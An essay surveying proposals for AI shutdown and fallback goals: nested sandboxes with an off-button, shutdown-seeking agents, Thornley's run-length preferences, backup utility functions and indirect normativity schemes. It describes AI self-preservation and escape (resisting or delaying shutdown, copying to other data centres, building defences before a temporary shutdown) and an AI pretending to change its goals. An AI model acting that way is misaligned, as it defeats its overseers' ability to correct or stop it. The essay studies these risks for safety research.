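His design puts one sandbox inside another. A sandbox is a restricted computing environment from which the AI isn't meant to escape. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability provides a way out. A simple, fast and reliable off-button is just outside it. The outer sandbox is as strong as the builders can make it. If they fear the AI will learn to manipulate people, they can make the inner sandbox open when the AI solves puzzles about what other people are thinking, chosen to be easier than manipulating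 someone.

He states what would have to be true for this to guarantee safety:

- Every dangerous combination of abilities contains a weaker combination that is enough to reach the button.
- Developers test an AI with abilities between those two levels before they build a dangerous one.
- That AI immediately presses the button.
- People then stop building stronger AIs.

If all four hold, nobody ever builds a dangerous AI. An example with hacking scores shows how this guarantee could fail. If a system needs a score of 40 to get out of the inner sandbox and 60 to be a real danger, one that scores 50 shuts itself down and serves as a warning. If developers go straight from a system that scores 35 to one that scores 70, they get no warning. A system that scores only 30 for hacking but is extremely persuasive could also be dangerous, if the developers forgot to provide a way out for persuasive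 systems.

Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong" and expects people to add to the problem. After each shutdown, a company could strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, until it had a dangerous system that couldn't reach the button. Or a system might run for years, until people were fully dependent on it, and then escape. He recommends puzzles that an AI solves either immediately or never.

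An AI might also waste time trying to escape. Conitzer thinks designers can set things up so that the AI does better by giving up after a short attempt and getting on with its work. A language model trained to complete every objective it receives might also postpone the shutdown until it had finished the useful task. In tests, some current models sometimes fail to obey plain instructions to allow a shutdown, which is consistent with this concern.

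He wants people to add the method to other safety measures and doesn't claim that it is enough by itself. He takes the same position as the defenders in the 2011 thread, but writes out the assumptions.

### What "off" has to cover

Under one of Goldstein and Robinson's definitions, an AI is shut down when its use of computing power falls below a threshold. That works for a program on one machine, but an AI could meet the definition by copying itself to another data centre and letting the original stop, unless the copy's computing power is counted too.

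An AI that aims to shut down, and that regards all its copies and all similar systems as itself, might try to destroy the world to be sure that none of them was still running. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge this risk, and also that training might produce an AI that tries to shut down as many times as possible. An AI that wants only a temporary shutdown may set up defences beforehand so that nobody can disable it permanently while it is off.

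Conitzer considers whether the AI's goal should be to press the button or to shut down. An AI that aims to press the button might do so and keep running, while one that aims to shut down might blow up the world. He suggests requiring the AI to press the button and shut down *as a result*. He also wants it to do this quickly and without changing much else, which brings back the difficulty of measuring impact.

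Successors are harder to deal with. An AI that has to produce paperclips to earn its shutdown might build other AIs to help, without giving them the goal of shutting down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that these helpers would pose the same risks to the AI as AI poses to people, so it would probably give them that safe goal too. But it only needs them to behave until it has shut down, because what they do afterwards has no effect on its goal.

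Even a system with no copies may have unfinished work. Soares and colleagues give the example of an AI that has started constructing a building when the shutdown signal arrives. If it stops controlling its cranes immediately, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take the building down first, parts of the AI must keep running for hours or days. If it has to dispose of dangerous materials, someone must define "dangerous" and "dispose of", and an optimiser can exploit both definitions.

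In the programmer's case, the unfinished work could be a planet covered with self-copying factories, which would keep running after the AI that designed them was switched off. "Off" is still a far simpler outcome than "Lord of the Universe", because early in a project it can mean little more than cutting the power. Specifying "off" gets more complicated the longer the AI has been working, so this kind of fallback needs an early trigger.

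### No preference between shorter and longer runs

Indifference and shutdown-seeking both depend on how the AI compares stopping early with continuing. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button, even when doing so leaves them worse off. It also shows that a more patient agent will give up more to manipulate the button. For example, suppose an agent earns 1 unit a year. If it values each year at 90% of the one before, an endless future is worth 10 units. At 99%, that future is worth 100 units, so the agent has ten times as much to lose by stopping.

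Under those conditions, an agent leaves the button alone only if it values a short run and a long run exactly equally, which is the narrow range in the table. If the long run yields even one extra paperclip, the agent has a reason to resist shutdown.

Thornley's solution is to drop the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of futures. A person might have no preference between a job in Lisbon and a job in Oslo, and still have none if the Lisbon job pays ten euros more. If she had valued the jobs exactly equally, the extra ten euros would have made her prefer Lisbon. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences between runs of the same length, but none between runs of different lengths. Such an agent prefers 100 clips to 90 if it stops tonight, and 200 to 190 if it stops next week, but it has no preference between 100 clips tonight and 200 next week. If it gives up 10 clips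 to delay its shutdown, it ends up with fewer clips at either length, and it has no preference for the longer run that would make up for the loss.

Thornley and several co-authors tested part of this in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that postpones its shutdown. Their reward shrinks each time the agent repeats a run length, so the agent gets the most reward by varying how long it runs before shutdown. Agents trained this way learned to collect coins effectively at each length and to choose between lengths nearly at random, whereas agents trained with an ordinary reward tended to settle on one length.

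So training can produce the intended pattern of choices, at least in very simple agents. This doesn't establish that a powerful planner with the same pattern would never use resources to resist a shutdown. The proposal also works much better for a fallback that ends the run than for one that starts a new project. An AI that is making someone Lord of the Universe keeps running, so having no preference about run length doesn't stop it from interfering with the trigger.

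### A tolerable second best

The fallback could also be a modest goal that the AI keeps pursuing. In 2016 Caspar Oesterheld proposed "backup utility functions", which take over if the main one fails. The backup only has to describe a future that people could tolerate, not the best one. In *Suffering-Focused AI Safety* (2016), Gloor argued that avoiding very bad outcomes might be much easier than getting everything right, and that people should identify the futures they least want and avoid them.

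*Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* describes two ways engineers make critical systems more reliable. Redundancy means having a spare, such as a backup generator for a hospital. A fail-safe design leaves the system in a harmless state when something breaks. For example, a lift's brakes clamp when the power fails. A backup utility function is a spare, but its designers also aim for a harmless state when they choose its goal.

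A fallback helps only when it doesn't fail for the same reason as the main goal. Suppose the main goal fails in 40 cases out of 100 and the fallback fails independently a quarter of the time. Both then fail in 10 cases. But if 30 of the 40 failures come from a bad definition of "person", and the fallback uses the same definition, both fail in those 30 cases and in a quarter of the other 10, for a total of 32.5. The fallback therefore has to be easier to specify than the main goal, and should share as few of its concepts as possible. "Lord of the Universe" is a poor choice by this standard because it depends on the concepts of people, obedience and well-being. "Stop, and hand control back to the operators" needs fewer concepts, but it works only if the operators can still take control.

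The designers also have to specify what counts as failure, which can be easy. Soares's diamond-making AI adopted a new physics with no basic atoms, so its goal no longer referred to anything in its most probable model of the world. A program could detect this without any concept of human values. It would add up the probabilities of all the models that contain something the goal refers to, and switch to the backup if the total fell below one half. But it would never switch for a paperclip maximizer with the right concept of a paperclip, because that AI would cause a catastrophe by pursuing its goal exactly as written.

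## Would writing such an instruction amount to solving friendly AI?

Even the simplest fallback needs a trigger and an outcome that the AI gets right. Some people conclude that writing one saves no work. A programmer who could tell an AI what "Lord of the Universe" means, and when to bring it about, could have told it to do something good from the start. As numbered premises, the argument goes:

1. A fallback instruction works only if the AI has a correct trigger and a correct outcome.
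2. Anyone who can express a correct trigger and outcome to an AI can also express "do what we would want".
3. An AI with the instruction "do what we would want" is a friendly AI.
4. So anyone who can write a working fallback can already build a friendly AI, and the fallback is no shortcut.

Yudkowsky reportedly thinks that a perfect safeguard may be no easier to build than an AI that wants what its makers want, which supports this conclusion. The thread that reports his view, *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?*, also has a longer argument for premise 2. A contributor imagines giving a paperclip maximizer the rule "don't murder". The machine freezes everyone alive in carbonite, a material from science fiction, which stops them from interfering without murdering anyone.

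The programmer could forbid that too, and go on to write ten thousand rules. But ancient Romans writing such a list might have left out rules against cancer-causing radiation, which they knew nothing about, and slavery, which they practised. The rules also need exceptions, since people would want an AI to disable a gunman to prevent a massacre. A list with every rule and exception would contain all of human values. The programmer could then drop the list and ask the AI to make paperclips in a way that people wouldn't consider a horrifying catastrophe.

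This is a good argument about a fallback that has to rule out every possible catastrophe. But a fallback can have a more modest goal, and premise 2 then looks much weaker.

### A task with almost no values in it

Yudkowsky gives the example of asking a powerful AI to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells but not their molecules, on a plate and then stop, without destroying the world. Such a pair doesn't occur naturally, so the AI would need biotechnology well beyond what people have, and a system able to invent that could do enormous damage.

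Biologists could write a test for the outcome of the strawberry task, requiring both strawberries to have the same kinds of cells in the same arrangement. That outcome has nothing to do with justice, friendship or a good life. The condition about not destroying the world is harder to specify, but a rough idea of people being alive and unharmed would cover most of it. Premise 2 is therefore false as a general rule, because someone might manage to express the strawberry task to an AI without being able to express "do what we would want".

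Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can direct a powerful AI at a chosen goal, even the one in his strawberry example, so he isn't using the example to show that the problem is easy.

Unlike the strawberry example, "Lord of the Universe" requires the AI to take into account nearly everything the programmer values, because it has to pick out a reign she would endorse. Premise 2 is therefore close to right for this outcome. If she can express "what I would want if I thought about it properly", she has most of what she needs to express "what we would want", though she still lacks a rule for combining the wishes of people who disagree.

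### Whose wishes the AI serves

Premise 3 has a different fault, because a correctly specified goal can serve one person at the expense of everyone else, and an AI with such a goal isn't friendly. Suppose the fallback works perfectly and the programmer becomes Lord of the Universe exactly as she meant. She may be kind to other people, or she may use her power to take revenge on them.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines a man called Dennis who thinks it would be fair for him to own the world. People raised Dennis as an objection to any plan that claimed to be fair, since Dennis would call it unfair. Yudkowsky answered that he would delete the speaker's own name from any advice before reading it, and asked what general policy the speaker would then recommend. Nobody would recommend giving the world to Dennis. The programmer's line is the same proposal as Dennis's,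 with her name in place of his.

The same essay divides the work of building a friendly AI into three problems: keeping a well-specified goal unchanged while the system rewrites itself, choosing something nice for the system to do, and finding a framework in which the goal doesn't wipe out the human species, as the goal of making people smile might. Yudkowsky thought the first was relatively straightforward in theory, called the third the hard part, and placed the second midway between them. To get a working "Lord of the Universe" line, the programmer would have to solve the first and third problems, and she could still get the second wrong.

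Another problem with Premise 3 is that an AI may not act on an instruction it has been given, even if it understands English well. In *The backup plan*, a LessWrong discussion, someone hoped that an AI could solve this problem for itself. In this scenario, Alice, a young AI who is neither friendly nor malicious, reads about friendly AI and decides to become friendly, perhaps because people would then trust her with more freedom.

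One reply was that if friendliness conflicts with Alice's goals, she would adopt it only by mistake, and if it doesn't, she is already friendly. Another participant added that an AI with stable, unfriendly goals would do better to pretend to change than to change. The original poster answered that Alice's goals might not have settled yet, and that he meant the idea as a last resort for builders who had got nearly everything right. The objection is sound for an AI whose goals are fixed but weaker for one whose goals are still forming. However, nobody in the discussion explained how reading about friendliness would push an AI with unsettled goals in the right direction.

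The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that writing a working "Lord of the Universe" line would require most of the technical means for building a friendly AI. Whoever had those means could use them for good or bad ends. How much the two tasks overlap depends on the outcome the line specifies.

| What someone has to solve | Two strawberries | Programmer as Lord | Friendly AI for everyone |
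|---|---|---|---|
| Refer to particular things in the world, such as cells or a brain | yes | yes | yes |
| Work out what one person would endorse | no | yes | yes |
| Combine the wishes of people who disagree | no | no | yes |
| Make the AI pursue the goal and keep it when it rewrites itself | yes | yes | yes |

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Several people have tried to write down the goal of a friendly AI without listing human values. They use indirect specification, which means telling an AI how to find out what people want instead of describing it. Coherent extrapolated volition is the best-known attempt.

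Yudkowsky introduces the idea of volition with an example about one person. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but in another sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what he wants in that sense his *volition*. A helper who gives Fred box A does what he asked but doesn't help him get the diamond.

Knowing where the diamond is changes Fred very little, but Yudkowsky's definition also involves larger changes. It covers what people would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is to protect others. An AI that can inspect Fred's mind finds that he simply hates Steve, believes hatred is never a reason to kill, and would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky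 concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. The same reasoning might exclude the programmer's wish to be Lord of the Universe, if she would be ashamed of it after thinking it over.

Yudkowsky names three quantities that an AI would have to keep track of.

- Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. There may be only a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow.
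- Muddle is self-contradiction. If you got the banana you wouldn't want it, and if you didn't get it you would complain.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now.

To go from one person to everyone, he added a rule about coherence, under which a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He gave no formula, but if each person in the smaller group counted eight times as much, for example, that group would outweigh the larger one by 80 to 60. He also thought it should be easier to prevent something than to make it happen. If people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons nobody can follow today, the AI shouldn't make people eat cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying it.

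The proposal is fairly definite about the AI's starting point, which is the minds of living people, perhaps from complete readouts of their brains. It mostly doesn't define what the AI would do with them. Yudkowsky calls this procedure "the dynamic" and says it does "something complicated". He warns that the label guarantees nothing, since someone could apply it to a process that replaces a person with a potted plant and reads messages in its waving leaves. He thought it would be hopeless to write the procedure with ordinary programming skills, so people would have to teach it to a generally intelligent AI.

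He hoped the first version wouldn't have to be exactly right. It would ask people's extrapolated selves what procedure they would prefer, and they might choose a different one or no AI at all. The programmers could tinker with the first version for years. In 2011, a critic on LessWrong said this made no sense. The critic argued that an AI can't extrapolate anybody's volition until it is already more capable than a person, so it might start improving itself rapidly while its makers were still tinkering. Any other AI builder could also claim that years of tinkering made a project safe. I think this is the most serious objection to the 2004 plan, because it concerns the step that was supposed to make the missing definition tolerable.

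Another objection was about the result. Yudkowsky conceded that if 80% of people were selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. A libertarian-leaning questioner wanted certain rights protected whatever the majority wished. Yudkowsky refused, because writing those rights in beforehand would make the programmers rulers of humanity, and he expected to get at least three wrong if he wrote down ten. The most he would allow was a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no.

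The proposal has its own fallbacks. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should leave the matter pending, call a programmer or shut down. If their extrapolated selves don't want the whole arrangement, it should replace itself or shut down. Yudkowsky stresses that this second fallback follows from doing what people would want and isn't an extra clause. This is the best case for premise 4, because the trigger, "people would object to this", covers paperclips, staples and everything else, but an AI can evaluate it only if it can already extrapolate what people want.

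### A utility function that nobody can compute

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to be more exact. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's name for indirect specification applied to values. Christiano thought he had written the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that it wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

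The definition has two steps:

H = the simplest model that fits the recorded inputs and outputs of one person

U = the utility function that H produces after reflecting at length in a suitable environment

The AI is then supposed to maximise U. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a personal blog, explains that the model brain might spend centuries thinking about what is good, and compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). That number is exactly defined, but nobody could count the primes one by one, because the limit alone has about 4 × 10^29 digits.

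The comparison also shows that the AI would need a way to reason about the result without computing it. Mathematicians know a good deal about that number without counting, because they have a theorem by which roughly one in every 9 × 10^29 numbers below the limit is prime. There is no similar theorem for what a woman would decide after 500 years of thought. Christiano later listed as a basic concern that an AI might become powerful without being able to reason about such an abstract definition.

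The definition refers to only one thing in the world, a set of recordings of one person. It doesn't have to define "happiness" or "paperclip", because the simulated person can use her own concepts. But the recordings have to determine how she would behave over centuries in surroundings unlike any she has known. The simplest model that fits a week of recordings may copy her well for that week and then behave differently from her.

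In a comment on *Human Minds are Fragile*, Christiano separated the two steps. He thought other methods had mostly replaced the first, and that the second was probably more important. He called the second step "explicit" extrapolation because it determines what a person would conclude by working out what she would do in a favourable environment.

*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects to that second step. It argues that Christiano formalised a way of safely handing the work to simulated people, and left them to decide how to extrapolate anyone's values. That description is accurate, but it needn't count against the proposal, because people who don't know how to extrapolate values might reasonably prefer to give the question to someone with far more time.

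Others asked whether the AI could influence her answer, since it scores higher if she produces a utility function that is easy to satisfy. It can't send her messages, but if she tries to predict what the AI will do with each possible answer, the AI's policy affects what she writes. A defender replied that the simulation should take no input and should not run a copy of the AI. Another participant suspected that the simulated people would eventually want to reason about the AI anyway, to be sure their answer was safe.

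### Finding values in a brain

The critic of outsourcing wanted researchers instead to find the procedure human brains use to make decisions, idealise it by its own standards, and give the result to the AI. June Ku's MetaEthical.AI is a detailed attempt along these lines, written as a program that could run in principle.

Ku assumes that the AI has unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of the world, including the adult human brains in it. For each brain, the program looks for a decision algorithm that matches the brain's causal processes, explains its behaviour compactly, and represents the person as reasonably rational. The program reads the person's beliefs and values from that algorithm. It then looks for the standards by which the person decides what to value, and works out what those standards imply. Fred's belief that hatred is never a reason to kill would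 be one such standard.

Ku's definition is the most direct attempt to define what Yudkowsky left as "something complicated". It points to actual brains instead of recordings. The undefined part is now in its assumptions, because nobody has a complete causal model of even one brain, and the definition doesn't show that a simpler approximation would give a similar answer.

A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* doubted that the standards would settle enough, because people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings and the status games they are playing. The same basic standards may therefore lead to very different conclusions. The commenter also asked what happens to people whose circumstances make them want to freeze their views against further reflection. The AI would have to either preserve whatever they believe now or overrule their wish. The commenter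 preferred Christiano's design in one respect, because it assumes less about what morality is.

### Pointing at a person with a file

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, usually shortened to QACI, returns to asking a person, but uses an unusual pointer. It works roughly as follows.

1. A person receives a large file of random data, the "question". After a fixed interval, perhaps a day, she saves another file, the "answer".
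2. The formal goal considers many possible mathematical models of the world, giving more weight to simple ones, and finds where the two files occur in each.
3. It replaces the random data with a real question of the same size and works out what answer the person would have saved.
4. Her answer can ask for another interval with a new question, which may include her notes from the one before.
5. The final answer says how the AI should score its actions.

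If each interval lasts a day, a chain of 3,650 gives her about ten years of thinking, although each morning she would have only her notes from the day before. As in Christiano's proposal, the AI has to estimate the result of those ten years of work, but nobody has to carry them out.

The file replaces a definition of "me". A random one-megabyte file has 8 million bits, so the chance that another random file of that size matches it is 1 in 2^8,000,000. This makes it a far more distinctive label than a name or an account number. But the definition still has to select the right occurrence of the file, since someone might make a backup copy or a later computer might simulate the room. It also has to specify what it means for a pattern of matter to contain a file. Under a sufficiently contrived code, any rock contains any file, so the definition must favour simple codes, and how strongly it favours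 them affects what counts as containing the file.

QACI also assumes an AI that takes a mathematical expression as its goal and pursues what the expression denotes. Training a network on examples doesn't obviously produce such an AI, so even a perfect formula could have no more effect on a trained system than the programmer's sentence in an unread file.

### Serving one person takes most of the same machinery

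Christiano's definition uses a model of one person, and Leake's can also start with a single person in a room. Both proposals for a friendly AI therefore contain a complete method for finding out what one individual would say after long reflection. Asking the simulated person "what would be best for everyone?" may produce a friendly AI. Changing the question to "what would be best for you?" alters only a few words in one file, but the result is close to a carefully written Lord of the Universe.

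*Indirect decision theory* states the one-person goal in a line. The utility of a world w is

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealised process of reflection

To use this, the AI has to identify the speaker, predict her judgement, and decide which process counts as idealised. It also needs a rule for cases where she contradicts herself. Replacing "I" with "we" raises two more questions, which are who counts (for example, whether infants and people with severe brain damage do) and how to combine their answers. These two questions are large, but they belong more to politics and moral philosophy than to computer science.

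The same overlap came up in *The Friendly AI Game*, a 2011 thread where some participants proposed goals for an AI and others explained how those goals would go wrong. One participant suggested "don't do anything your designer wouldn't approve of", with a simulated copy of the designer checking every plan. Another replied that this sounded like coherent extrapolated volition for one person.

Another participant described an AI that plans to make ten thousand tiny changes to the world. Each is harmless alone, but some add up to a catastrophe. The designer can't read about every change, so the AI has to summarise the plan, and to do that it must know which consequences matter to him. The participant argued that an AI that knew this wouldn't need the designer's oversight.

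The reply was the example of a waitress who tells a customer that the chocolate ice cream contains crushed peanuts. She doesn't know whether he cares, but she knows it is worth asking. The first participant agreed that this was a good point. The example shows that an AI can consult someone without a full model of his values. But the waitress still needs to know that peanuts are worth mentioning and the colour of the spoon isn't. With ten thousand unfamiliar changes, knowing what to mention becomes most of the task.

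Yudkowsky rejected starting with an AI that serves each person's volition separately, because the programmers would have to decide permanently how the separate wishes interact. A collective procedure can choose to become an individual one, but the reverse is impossible. The programmer's fallback instruction is even more restrictive, since only she could ever loosen it. If she is decent, she could order the AI to ask everyone else what they want. The fallback would then lead to a friendly AI, but only because of her character.

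### Hoping for a goal that is good enough

The opposing hope is that a much simpler goal would be enough. In September 2011 the critic who had objected to Yudkowsky's tinkering asked LessWrong for backup plans in case a self-improving AI turned out to be easy to build. Coherent extrapolated volition involves so many hard problems that it probably wouldn't be ready in time. The critic wanted a utility function that a team could specify quickly and correctly and that would make a good future more likely, even if it wasn't a complete answer.

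The critic suggested having the AI simulate the Earth many times, decades ahead, and letting a team of people pick the best outcome to release into the real world. Someone asked what people would owe the inhabitants of simulated worlds that went badly, and how the team would notice a future that looked fine for decades and then collapsed. The critic proposed stopping bad runs early, saving enough data to recreate the people later, and letting promising runs continue until a good outcome arrived. Another participant objected that an AI can't simulate an Earth containing an AI as capable as itself faster than real time. The critic admitted that the wish was still quite complex.

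A bolder proposal was to pick one value that people consider important, give up the rest, and let the AI alter people until they were happy with the result. Its proposer thought this would be much better than extinction and much easier to program. One person replied that hardly any AI researchers would agree to kill everybody for a universe full of pleasure. Someone else thought the outcome sounded worse than extinction, so participants didn't even agree that the goal was "good enough". Deciding that a simple goal is tolerable requires the kind of value judgement the goal was meant to avoid.

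Another candidate was "Kill no one, and let people vote on everything else." The participant defending it found difficult cases immediately. An AI might freeze people at the point of death and revive a few of them later, or scan them destructively and run them as software.

Someone else suggested millions of AIs, each with the values of one person, which could negotiate a joint plan. Critics answered that a single person's values aren't much easier to extract than humanity's, and that just one AI willing to destroy the planet could ruin the plan. They preferred one AI that gave each person an equal share of the universe and let people trade, but that is no longer a simple goal.

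*What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?* ("FOOM" is slang for very rapid self-improvement) describes a more modest idea, in which an AI could value keeping the world roughly as it is, stay below fixed limits on thousands of kinds of resources, and hunt down other AIs that were growing too powerful. Its proposer claimed only that this might be less risky than doing nothing. I think this is the most defensible form of the hope, because it aims for less than a good future and only has to be safer than a dangerous present. It still needs a definition of "roughly as it is" that permits cures for diseases, and an AI that is strong enough to defeat its rivals but never uses that strength for anything else.

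One respondent to the request for backup plans dismissed them all as "get-out-of-thinking-free cards". *Advice for AI makers* contains a similar reply to someone who wanted safety tips for a friend, saying that friendly AI had no quick fix and would take several geniuses a decade or two. These answers are too sweeping, since "stop early" and "make two strawberries" require less description than human values. But they fit most of the plans in the 2011 thread, which became complicated once someone asked about a particular case. One participant asked how hard it would be to point an AI at a specific person's brain, at one moment in time, and tell it to adopt that person's utility function. A programmer trying to specify "me" would face the same problem.
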